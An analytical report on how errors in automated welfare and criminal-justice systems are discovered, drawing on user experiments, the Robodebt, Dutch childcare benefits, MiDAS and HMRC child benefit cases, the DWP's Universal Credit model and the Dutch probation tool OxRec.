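One small experiment had a more encouraging result. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, asked 42 people to predict how many bicycles a hire service would rent out in a given hour. They deliberately trained a readable model on too little data so that it made visible mistakes, such as predicting more rentals in strong winds. Graphs showed how each factor affected the model's predictions.

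The researchers told participants that the model was imperfect. Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model got badly wrong, and saw the true number after each. Their predictions for new cases were then off by 99 bicycles on average, compared with 121 for the model. When asked to identify where the model was weakest, they chose correctly about 33% of the time, while guessing would have been correct 17% of the time.

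The study had no group without the graphs, so the improvement may be due more to the warning, the practice or common sense about cycling than to the graphs. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a page of written guidance. The participants were in a much better position to notice errors than Dana's official, who has had no warning about the software and never learns which of the people it flagged were honest. The people testing a dog-breed model in Adebayo and colleagues' study likewise turned against a faulty model only when they had both a warning and the right kind of explanation.

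### When the decision is about oneself

Nobody in these experiments judged a decision about themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Warren and Mishra and their respective colleagues paid a fixed sum, so participants lost nothing by accepting a wrong output. Palod and colleagues offered bonuses of up to two dollars, and Kruschel and colleagues offered up to eight pounds. In the car experiment, people typically spent 17 minutes on 16 cars and several questionnaires. These conditions are fairly similar to those of an official who has forty files and won't have to repay anything if a decision is wrong. But Dana stands to lose her income and would probably spend a weekend on a single decision.

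She also knows things that the system doesn't. Palod and colleagues' results give some idea of how much this could matter. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution. Those who saw only the answer, with no explanation, judged 80.0% of the answers correctly when they had said they knew the solution, and 46.7% when they had said they couldn't solve the problem. The best explanation raised the second figure only to 58.9%. Knowledge made a much bigger difference than any explanation, though these percentages are based on small numbers of responses.

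Dana knows whose wages are on her file, so on that question she is like the people who knew the solution. She is like those who couldn't solve the problem when she has to judge whether the agency's statistics about cafés are sound, and a fluent explanation of the statistics could mislead her as it misled them. The experiments therefore probably understate how well affected people would spot false facts about themselves, but they give no reason to think those people would be good at spotting a bad model.

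Professionals who have met the person may have some of the same advantage. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* describes caseworkers who justified departing from a score partly on the grounds that it didn't take context into account.

Having a lot at stake can also distort judgement. A claimant who did cheat has as much reason to dispute the decision as Dana has, and an honest claimant may pay because an official letter frightens her. A test closer to Dana's situation would give volunteers copies of their own earnings records, with a stranger's wages added to some of them. The researchers could compare how many people notice the error when they see only a total, an explanation, or the record itself. They would also have to count how many people object to correct records.

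### A tool for social counsellors

Claimants who receive such a letter often take it to someone who knows the benefit system. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) worked with social counsellors to design a tool for understanding and contesting the output of a welfare fraud detection system. They asked what the counsellors needed to know, turned the answers into requirements, and then built and evaluated rough and more finished versions of the tool.

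The counsellors prioritized procedural information and a way to explore the model's predictions for themselves. Procedural information mattered because contesting a decision involves the client and the social agencies as well as the counsellor. Exploring the predictions is close to the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend and to Huang and Grote's proposal for caseworkers who help people question a model.

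The explanations let the counsellors find possible grounds for a challenge and discuss them with clients. When the explanations were conversational, counsellors could ask about anything that seemed odd. They insisted that explanations be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how the information might affect a client emotionally. The study was qualitative, so it doesn't measure how many more wrong accusations counsellors would catch with the tool.

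It may be safer for a client to read the explanation with a counsellor than alone. Schmude and three co-authors had earlier interviewed people without technical training about two systems, one for predicting employment and one for monitoring health (*Information That Matters*, 2024). Explanations made the participants more confident, but the participants had trouble finding the information they needed and judging how well they had understood it. Those who thought a system was risky wanted to know why it had been introduced, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked.

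In Dana's case, a counsellor could use such a tool to see that the points for a change of address pushed the score over the threshold, and might know when those points lapse. But the counsellor would need Dana to say when she moved.

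## Official inquiries into welfare systems

An agency that applies one faulty rule to everybody makes the same mistake thousands of times, and advice centres, tribunals and members of parliament eventually hear about it from many people at once. Official inquiries then investigate with powers that claimants don't have. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview. With such access, an inquiry can establish who knew about a fault while the system was in use and what they did about it.

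### Robodebt and the 26 fortnights

Under Robodebt, which began with trials in 2015 and ran until 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services spread people's earnings over fortnights, much as Dana's agency divided her yearly earnings by twelve. But the law set benefits by what a person actually earned in each fortnight.

The department compared the yearly pay that employers had reported to the tax office with what each recipient had declared. When the two differed, it told the recipient to explain the difference online. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't disprove the employer's figure, or agreed that it was right, the software divided the pay evenly over the period the employer had named, which was often the whole financial year. It recorded an overpayment wherever the average was higher than the recipient could earn before the benefit fell.

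Suppose, with invented figures, that the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. Lee earns $1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. Then the job ends, and Lee claims the full benefit for the other half, truthfully declaring no earnings. Lee's pay for the year is $19,500, an average of $750 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
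|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,500 | $0 |
| Averaged earnings | $750 | $750 |
| Benefit received | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | $0 | $600 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | $325 | $325 |

The averaged figures imply that Lee was overpaid $275 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of $3,575. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, bringing the demand to $3,932.50, although Lee owes nothing. Under these rules, anyone who worked for half the year and earned more than $400 a fortnight would get a false debt. The same averages imply that Lee was underpaid $4,225 in benefits while working, but the department used the scheme only to look for money that people owed.

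Everything Lee sees on the screen is correct, including the employer's name and the total of $19,500. The Royal Commission describes people who logged on, confirmed figures like these because they were true, and got a debt as a result. Nobody had warned them that the software would spread the total over fortnights when they hadn't worked, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

Uneven earnings are common among people on benefits. A report for the commission, summarised on the tax policy site Austaxpolicy, points out that averaging is particularly unreliable for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

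Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 of the largest discrepancies a year. They checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact dates. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of the people whose cases the online system had handled.

The department could have predicted that most people would fail to disprove the figures. In its 2015 trials, only about 40% of people had made contact. It was asking about earnings from as long as five years earlier, though its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Many of its letters went to old addresses. Staff had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

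### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the first trial, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and said no change in the law was necessary.

By December 2016, three months after the full launch, newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts. The country's main welfare federation wrote to the minister explaining how averaging produced these debts, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

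An agency can correct hundreds of errors and still keep the rule that causes them if it settles each challenge individually. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled several times that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department obeyed each ruling only in the case concerned and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other people couldn't cite them in their own appeals. When a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated it as zero, hoping to end the case without a judgment.

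The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, opened an inquiry in early 2017. Officials first gave him a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, without the 2014 advice. When he pressed them, they produced the 2014 advice but falsely said the department had since changed the scheme to deal with it. He reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts from the available information, and ministers quoted him against their critics for the next two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

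The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. It refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and also wrote off debts. A parliamentary report, *Accountability and justice*, puts the number of people with unlawful debts at about 433,000. Unlike Lee, some of them had been overpaid, but the Royal Commission could not say how many because the department had never established what they earned.

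On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation, on top of $112 million from an earlier settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered for a share. The applicants had asked for $403.55 million of the $475 million to go to those people, according to a Federal Court of Australia notice (2025). Split equally, that would be about $3,200 each. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that the judge thanked two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. Fixed payments were due to start in October 2026, and people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

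### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and settles the amount after the end of the year. In the scandal over this allowance, the rule that ruined families was separate from the discriminatory risk model and older than it, although people often describe the scandal as the work of a racist algorithm.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and if they couldn't prove that they had paid all of their part, the authority reclaimed the whole year's allowance. Suppose a family had childcare costs of €12,000, of which the state paid €10,000, and had receipts for €1,900 of its own €2,000. A proportionate rule would reduce the allowance by about €83 for the missing €100, but the authority would demand the full €10,000. It also classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which excluded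 them from ordinary repayment plans. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019.

The risk model came into use in 2013. It learned from past cases, scored applications and flagged the highest-scoring ones for officials to check. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

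The model influenced which families officials checked, and the repayment rule determined how much a family owed if a receipt was missing. If officials had chosen applications at random, the same rule would have ruined other families instead. With a fair repayment rule, the model would still have been discriminatory, but a parent it flagged might have lost €83. Some of the best-known victims were not flagged by the model. In 2014 the authority stopped the allowances of a few hundred families because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

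Parents and their lawyer fought those cases for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of them in August 2017, and reporters and two members of parliament found many more affected families. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. In its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee blamed ministers, parliament and the courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned a month later. It has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

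Any parent told to repay €10,000 over a €100 discrepancy could see what was wrong with the repayment rule without a technical investigation. Many argued this in court, but the courts rejected their argument until 2019. Parents couldn't have discovered from their own files, however, that nationality was used as an input. This came to light because investigators could examine the authority's internal workings.

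### Fraud findings without an official

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' statements with employers' reports, going back several years. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account that the person had stopped using when the benefit ended. Anyone who didn't answer within ten days could receive a finding of fraud that no official had reviewed. The penalty was up to four times the overpayment, plus interest. The agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds, and some people first heard of the accusation when it did.

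The software also averaged earnings, as Robodebt did, but across the weeks of a quarter. Someone who worked for the first six weeks and then claimed benefit would appear to have worked for the whole quarter.

The legal definition of fraud requires that a person knowingly gave false information, and neither a mismatch nor an unanswered questionnaire can show what the person knew. Even when MiDAS correctly identified an overpayment, its finding of fraud could therefore be wrong.

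The agency later audited its own decisions. The commonly quoted error rate of about 93% comes from the first 22,427 automatic findings it re-examined. The completed review found that 85% of about 40,000 automatic findings were wrong, as were 44% of some 22,600 others in which staff had taken part. Staff may have handled clearer cases, so the difference doesn't measure how much they helped. Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for fraud accusations that staff had looked at.

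Legal clinics noticed the pattern because many of their clients had the same problem. Lawyers and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automatic findings that summer. By 2017 it had refunded about $21 million. In a separate class action, Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional rights, and the state then settled for $20 million.

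### Flights that nobody took

In the autumn of 2025, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, stopped the child benefit payments of 23,794 families and wrote to them asking for proof that they lived in the United Kingdom, as claimants normally must. HMRC had arranged for the Home Office to match its claimants against airline passenger data and return the names of those who seemed to have been away for more than twelve weeks. The process involved neither automatic decisions nor a learned model.

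The data recorded intentions to travel, and for this exercise covered only flights. A family that cancelled a holiday, or flew out and came back by ferry, could look as if it had emigrated. So could people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. A mother in another case was in hospital with sepsis when her flight left, according to The Detail's *Calls for inquiry*.

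HMRC knew about these limits, and in a 2024 pilot experienced staff first checked the payroll records for signs that the person was still working in Britain. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) explains why this check no longer came first. Experienced staff weren't available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers, and it thought the check was too complicated for them. At a workshop, operational and policy staff moved it to the end of the process. No senior official was responsible for the whole project. The Home Office data also went back five years instead of twelve months, which HMRC noticed only after the launch. Some of the parents it suspected were claiming for children born after the supposed absence.

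| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Families whose payments HMRC stopped | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Cleared later by payroll records | – | 5,327 |
| Eligible on other evidence | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 |
| **Eligible, as a share of all stopped** | **39%** | **59%** |

Most accounts blame the lack of a payroll check, which would have spared the 5,327 families whom payroll records later cleared but not the other 8,829 eligible families who lost their payments. The pilot included this check, yet 39% of the families it cut off were eligible. HMRC considered the pilot a success because its other child benefit checks found fraud or error in only 50% of cases, and it took the result as support for stopping payments immediately.

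Even the pilot may have been less accurate than its figures suggest. HMRC ended the benefit of people who didn't reply, so a family that found the letter too difficult counted as ineligible. The Detail reports that about 14% of the pilot's decisions against families were overturned on appeal. During the rollout, HMRC began to let people confirm by telephone that they lived in the country, and it thinks this explains why it found fewer ineligible claims than in the pilot. The drop could mean that some people lied on the telephone or that the pilot's paperwork was too difficult for some honest claimants, and HMRC's figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

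For trips to most European countries, families got a 14-page letter with 73 questions, which nobody had tested on claimants. HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, had made each decision to stop a payment. Staff therefore failed to catch at least 14,156 mistakes.

HMRC realised something was wrong in mid-October, about ten weeks after the launch and a month after it began opening cases in large numbers. Calls had risen from 4% of open cases in the week of 15 September to 13% two weeks later, and members of parliament and reporters were asking questions. HMRC could not detect the problem from formal complaints, because it counted them for child benefit as a whole, and the families it had cut off were about one in 300 of those receiving the benefit.

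It stopped opening cases at the end of October, apologised, and repaid what it had withheld from eligible families. By the end of December it had settled 93% of their cases. Compensation totalled £3,200, shared by 51 people.

HMRC took much longer to find out how often it had been wrong. An internal document had predicted that 64% of the suspensions would prove correct. In January 2026 the head of HMRC told a parliamentary committee that at least 71% had been incorrect, and in March he revised the figure to about 60%. The National Audit Office's press notice *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* puts the number of eligible claimants at "over 8000", apparently leaving out those whom payroll records had cleared.

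### What delayed discovery

| Case | Fault | People | From first use to halt | Who raised the alarm | What people got back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged yearly pay over fortnights | About 433,000 with debts | Trials 2015, public alarm December 2016, halt November 2019 | Recipients, welfare groups, press, tribunal members | $746m in refunds, then settlements of $112m and $475m |
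| Dutch childcare benefits | Reclaimed whole allowances over small gaps; used nationality in a risk model | More than 40,000 recognised parents | Rule in force by 2014, Ombudsman's report 2017, court reversal 2019 | Parents, their lawyer, Ombudsman, press, members of parliament | At least €30,000 each |
| MiDAS | Inferred fraud from mismatches and silence | About 40,000 automatic findings, 85% of them wrong | Launch October 2013, lawsuit April 2015, halt summer 2015 | Legal clinics, a trade union, press | About $21m in refunds and a $20m settlement |
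| HMRC child benefit | Treated flight data as proof of emigration | 23,794 families, at least 14,156 of them eligible | Rollout August 2025, alarm mid-October, halt end of October | Callers, members of parliament, press | Withheld benefit, plus £3,200 in compensation |

Complexity explains very little of the difficulty of finding the errors in these four cases. Robodebt's central fault was dividing income evenly across fortnights, and a claimant could describe HMRC's mistake in one sentence. The Dutch risk model was the only part where people had to look inside a learned system to find the problem, and even there the obstacle was access. Once investigators had access, it was not hard to recognise that citizenship was an input.

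Secrecy mattered more. In Australia, the damaging secrets were the 2014 legal advice and the unpublished tribunal rulings, and publishing the software would have exposed neither. In Michigan, many people didn't know they had been accused. Australia's Royal Commission recommended opening the rules and algorithms of automated systems to independent experts and publishing the tribunal's significant social security decisions.

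The longest delays came after the problems had been reported. Robodebt continued for 35 months after the press had explained what was wrong with it, and the Dutch repayment rule for more than two years after the Ombudsman's report. HMRC stopped within about two weeks. The families affected by HMRC's mistake lost money when it was made and knew they hadn't emigrated, whereas Robodebt asked people about pay from years before, so many couldn't tell whether the debt was real. The Australian government had also counted on large savings and publicly called the people concerned cheats, so stopping would have been embarrassing. But HMRC stopped even though it expected its scheme to save £366 million over five years. The four cases differ in too many ways to determine which of these factors mattered most.

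In several of these cases, people who didn't know how the software worked noticed the errors early, but they couldn't make the agency treat their case as one of thousands. Each had to prove something about their own payslips or flight.

### Faults without a scandal

Inquiries follow scandals, so they are a poor guide to how often systems fail or how failures usually come to light. An error that an analyst notices and corrects in testing, such as a bad date comparison, does not lead to an inquiry. Such errors may well be caught by someone reading the code, in which case inquiries make technical inspection look less useful than it is. Inquiries also search the archives for warnings when the outcome is already known. Cautious legal memos and angry letters presumably exist for many programs that turned out to be lawful, but nobody has compared them with the warnings about unlawful programs.

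A large fault closely related to Robodebt lasted much longer but caused no scandal. When a payslip covered parts of two benefit fortnights and didn't show which days the person had worked, Australian officials divided the pay evenly between the fortnights. Parliament of Australia's *Miscalculation* explains that they did this where the law didn't permit it. A fact sheet from the Department of Social Services (2026) shows that the affected debts go back to 2003 and that the practice lasted until the law changed in December 2020. That is about 17 years, compared with four for Robodebt.

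The mistake could raise or lower a person's benefit. In the invented example of a $600 benefit, suppose Lee earned $1,000, all in one fortnight. The correct reduction is $400. If officials put $500 in each of two fortnights, the reductions total $300, so Lee gains $100. If Lee earned $1,800, the correct reduction is the whole $600 for that fortnight, but splitting the pay produces two reductions of $350, so Lee loses $100. People seldom go to the press over amounts this small. The agencies themselves told the Ombudsman about the problem in 2023, after the tribunal had sent some debts back for recalculation. In *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*, Anderson reported that the agencies had paused about 13,000 debt reviews and that another 87,000 files might be involved.

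A single fault can affect many cases even when no software is involved. Flawed staff guidance led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. The department will have to review 200,000 cases to find them, which it expects to take about two years.

Official counts also over-represent people who were owed a refund or who challenged a decision. A family that received an allowance it wasn't entitled to has no reason to complain, and people who never claimed because the form frightened them don't appear in the files. The Royal Commission thought that some Australians paid debts they didn't owe because they were in no condition to dispute them. They could be refunded later only because the government cancelled every debt based on averaging, without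 making people prove their case.

### A model still under test

The Department for Work and Pensions is now testing a machine-learning model on live claims for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. The model helps choose which claims go to a Targeted Case Review, in which officials ask for evidence that the payments are correct. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that some of the criteria will stay confidential to protect the benefit system's integrity. Nobody has reported a fault in the model, which is still at a stage that the inquiries into other systems examined only in hindsight.

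The department says the model only helps to pick cases and staff make every decision. It also says that the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion, that existing equality safeguards apply, and that it will consider alternatives if the model performs badly. Its description of the model as a selection tool is fair, and asking for evidence does much less harm than automatically finding fraud. But HMRC's staff also made every decision, and whether the department's staff do better will depend partly on what happens to claimants' money during a review and to people who don't reply.

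The department's answers to parliament are accurate but easy to misread. In December 2024 a minister said that algorithm-driven risk scoring played no part in selecting these reviews (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals were correct, and how the results differed between protected groups. The department replied that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). It distinguishes these reviews from fraud investigations (Department for Work and Pensions, *DWP blocks £1 billion in incorrect payments*), but a claimant who has to send in her bank statements may not see the difference.

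Critics at the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, say that only 21% of reviews find a payment error and that the Department for Work and Pensions' earlier tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and foreign nationals. The programme had reviewed over a million claims by March 2025, according to the department's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025), so at that rate hundreds of thousands of people had a review that found no error. The 21% seems to describe reviews that officials selected without the model, so it is more a benchmark for the model than a criticism of it. If the model raised the share to 40%, the department could find the same number of errors with about half as many reviews.

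It could still do this by concentrating the reviews on disabled people, which the 40% alone would not show. Comparing a random sample of claims with the model's choices, group by group, would expose the problem, and the department could publish the results without disclosing any of its confidential criteria.

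## Risk scores in sentencing and probation

When a judge uses a risk score, nobody can yet check the prediction against what the defendant later does. A calculation error should be easier to catch, since anyone with the formula and the inputs can redo the calculation. But in the Netherlands, the probation service's software applied a public formula incorrectly for more than seven years.

### OxRec's two formulas

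Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, judges and prisons about suspects and convicted people. This advice influences decisions on pre-trial detention and sentences, according to the Dutch justice ministry's briefing note *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026). Until February 2026, officers preparing advice had to use the risk assessment tool OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism), which they completed about 44,000 times a year. They answered 13 questions on matters such as the person's age, sex, criminal record, income and drug use. OxRec then estimated the chance of any new offence, and of a violent one, within one year and within two. For offences of any kind, it classed a two-year risk below 30% as low and 50% or more as high.

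OxRec's calculation is simple. Each answer adds or subtracts a weight, and a formula turns the total into a percentage. For violent reoffending, being a woman lowers the total by 1.364 and misusing drugs raises it by 0.4117. The University of Oxford researchers who developed OxRec published all the weights.

The Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security compared the probation service's software with the published formula. In its report *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), it describes three faults that had been there since the service began using OxRec in 2018:

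- The software applied the formula for prisoners to everyone else, and the formula for everyone else to prisoners.
- It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as if they were not prisoners.
- In the general score, it gave drug misuse a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The prisoners' formula gives higher risks. In an invented example, it puts three people at 53% and the other formula puts them at 46%.

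| Person | Correct result | Software from 2018 | If programmers repair only the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not a prisoner | 46%, medium | 53%, high | 46%, medium |
| Prisoner for under six months | 53%, high | 53%, high | 46%, medium |
| Prisoner for six months or more | 53%, high | 46%, medium | 53%, high |

The swap makes the rating too high for the person outside prison and too low for the long-term prisoner. The short-term prisoner gets the right result only because two faults cancel out. The three results have the same average in the first two columns, so someone who checked only the average would think the software was working.

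The last column matters because the service repaired the swap in the autumn of 2025, while officers were still using OxRec. The ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), mentions several adjustments but describes only this repair. If the programmers left the six-month fault in place, the repair made short-term prisoners' scores wrong for the first time.

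The wrong drug weight has a smaller effect. In a Cox regression like OxRec, a total that is 0.059 too low lowers a correct risk of 50% to roughly 48%. That would move a person from high risk to medium, but most people are not that close to a threshold.

The service had also left out two of the original model's inputs. It dropped migration background because using it would have discriminated directly on ethnicity. Instead, everybody received 30.75% of the weight for a migrant, since 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had a migration background. The other missing input was severe mental illness, such as psychosis, for which there were no Dutch data. The software scored everybody as if they had no such illness, so the scores were too low for people who had one.

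### What the 21% counts

In Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), the press release, the Inspectorate put the share of recommendations with a wrongly assessed risk at about a quarter. The figures in its full report are lower:

| Risk category | Any new offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
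| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

"A quarter" might be the share of assessments with at least one of the two categories wrong, but the press release doesn't explain it.

The Inspectorate calculated these percentages from every possible combination of answers, over 2.9 million of them, rather than from real people. It scored each combination correctly and then as the software did, and counted every combination equally, however rare. Severe mental illness is a yes-or-no question, so it must be present in about half of the combinations, but one of OxRec's developers puts it at no more than 3% of comparable groups. Leaving out the illness always lowers the score, so the finding that most of the wrong scores were too low may depend partly on how the Inspectorate did the test.

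The "correct" calculation also includes migration background, so some of the differences that the Inspectorate counted as errors come from the service's refusal to use ethnicity. Nobody wants to correct those differences by adding ethnicity back. The Inspectorate prefers retraining the model without the missing inputs, so that the other weights adjust.

The real share of wrong categories could be well below 21% or somewhat above it. The service could find out by running its stored answers through the correct formula. It presumably still has many of those answers, because the Inspectorate says the service could have used the data collected since 2018 to retrain OxRec.

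### The developer's reply

Seena Fazel, one of the developers, responded in NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) that the errors arose in the local software, which the original developers had no part in, and that the Inspectorate had overstated the errors' effect. In his simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%.

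Fazel did not say whether he meant violent offences or all offences, or whether overestimates and underestimates offset each other in his average. The Inspectorate's figures can be roughly compared with his. For all offences, 75% of the combinations came out too low, by 4.9 percentage points on average, and the rest too high, by 6.2. The typical error is therefore about 5 points, but the average falls to about 2 if errors in opposite directions cancel. For violent offences, the same calculation gives a typical error of 0.9 points. Fazel's 1% may therefore be consistent with the Inspectorate's figures for violence but of little use for judging the general score, where the swap did more harm.

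He also rejected the complaint that OxRec relies on old Swedish data, because the developers had adapted it for the Netherlands. They did so after a test on 15,401 Dutch cases from 2011 and 2012 showed that it greatly overestimated reoffending. But the adaptation lowered everyone's result in the same way and kept the weights learned from Swedish prisoners held between 2001 and 2009. Given a random person who reoffended and a random person who didn't, OxRec scores the reoffender higher about 75% of the time in the Swedish data and 68% in the Dutch. Even with no software errors, it would have ranked nearly a third of such Dutch pairs the wrong way round.

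### Why nobody compared them

Publishing a risk formula does not protect people if the software calculates something else, as happened with OxRec. The developers tested the formula in a Dutch study, but the probation service then put a different calculation into its software and kept describing the tool as validated. Outsiders could read the formula's weights but could not inspect the program. Probation officers, who used the program, could not see the weights, so they could not tell which answers had produced a high score.

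Gijs van Dijck, a law professor, criticised OxRec in 2020, when the swap had been in place for two years. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* describes how he examined the research behind the tool and found wide margins of error and a risk of unequal treatment. The swap was not in that research, so he could not have found it there. His main concern was the score for a person's neighbourhood, which may reveal ethnicity. The service answered that this score changes the result by only 0–2% on average. That is a poor defence, because the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights accepts such a factor only if it substantially improves the predictions.

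A few test cases would have exposed the swap. An employee could have invented one prisoner and one person outside prison, worked out both results by hand and compared them with those on the screen. A defence lawyer might also have found the error. According to *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, the client, the prosecutor and the judge all received the results in an appendix to the advice. A lawyer who also had the 13 answers could have redone the calculation from the published study. There is no sign that anyone did, probably because people who distrust a risk score seldom suspect that it was calculated wrongly.

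The service's other risk tools allow a limited test of this explanation. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, officers use three questionnaires, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007. The Inspectorate found no faults in how the software calculated them. Officers can see the points for each answer, so a wrong total would be easy to notice. But whole-number points are also easier to program than two formulas with decimal weights, which may instead explain the lack of faults. The software also doesn't combine the three results, so officers have to do that themselves.

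Comparing predictions with later convictions could also have revealed the errors, but only if someone checked prisoners and other people separately. In the combined results, overestimates would have offset some of the underestimates. The service did not regularly make such checks.

Officers could not have been expected to notice either. They often don't learn whether a client reoffends. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was as reliable as flipping a coin, and the software showed them OxRec's result just before they entered their own judgement. In 2023 and 2024 their final judgement matched OxRec's result in 78% of cases. In some of those cases the officer must have reached the same view independently, and in others the officer probably followed the score. The Inspectorate interviewed five officers. Some said that OxRec could tip the balance when they were in doubt, and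 others said that they could certainly depart from it.

### Errors that benefit the person rated

Like a family that is paid too much in benefits, a prisoner whose score is too low has no reason to object, since he may get an earlier release or lighter conditions. Any future victim does not know the score exists. In the Inspectorate's test, about two-thirds of the wrong general categories were too low.

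This only partly explains the lack of complaints. The swap also gave people outside prison scores that were too high, and they had reason to complain. If it raised the category in one in a hundred assessments, it affected about 440 people a year. They didn't complain about the software because a score of 53% looks no more suspicious than one of 46%. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, could see that they were being asked for money they might not owe.

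Prosecutors also received the results and have an interest in challenging scores that are too low, but they had the same difficulty as the defendants. A serious crime can reveal an underestimate, as in the American bail case in which faulty data preceded a murder. It usually doesn't, because some people with a correct score of 20% also reoffend.

Underestimating someone's risk can also harm them. Probation advice can recommend treatment, and someone with psychosis whose risk looks low may be less likely to get it.

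### The pause and the missing answer

The Inspectorate warned the service and the ministry in mid-2025, but the service kept using OxRec until 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. In *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), State Secretary Van Bruggen told parliament that pausing earlier would not have been responsible, because so many officers needed new working arrangements. The register entry of December 2025 still listed the tool as in use and mentioned none of the faults. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported that the service's director called the findings "very confrontational".

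Officers now assess the risk without OxRec and have a colleague check their work. The service intends to bring the tool back after verifying the software and investigating whether the neighbourhood and income questions are discriminatory. The government promised parliament a progress report for autumn 2026. The Algorithm Register has listed OxRec as "in development" since February.

Nobody knows how many sentences the errors changed. The Inspectorate did not investigate how the scores affected advice, or how judges used the advice. The ministry says the effect on sentences can't be established afterwards, because nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have concluded with a different score. When a member of parliament asked whether there were known cases of people demonstrably punished too heavily because of the scores, Van Bruggen answered no (*Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan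 de Staatssecretaris*, 2026), but nobody has looked for such cases.

The ministry is right about the officers' judgement, but it could identify the people who received a wrong category. The Inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec's result. Recalculating those scores and reading the judges' reasons would show whether any judge had relied on a wrong score. This could find individual cases worth reopening, though it could not produce a national total because only some rulings are published.

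### What the court allowed in State v. Loomis

The company behind COMPAS, the American risk score that Rudin, Wang and Coker criticised, keeps the score's weights secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to decide whether a judge could consider a COMPAS score in sentencing.

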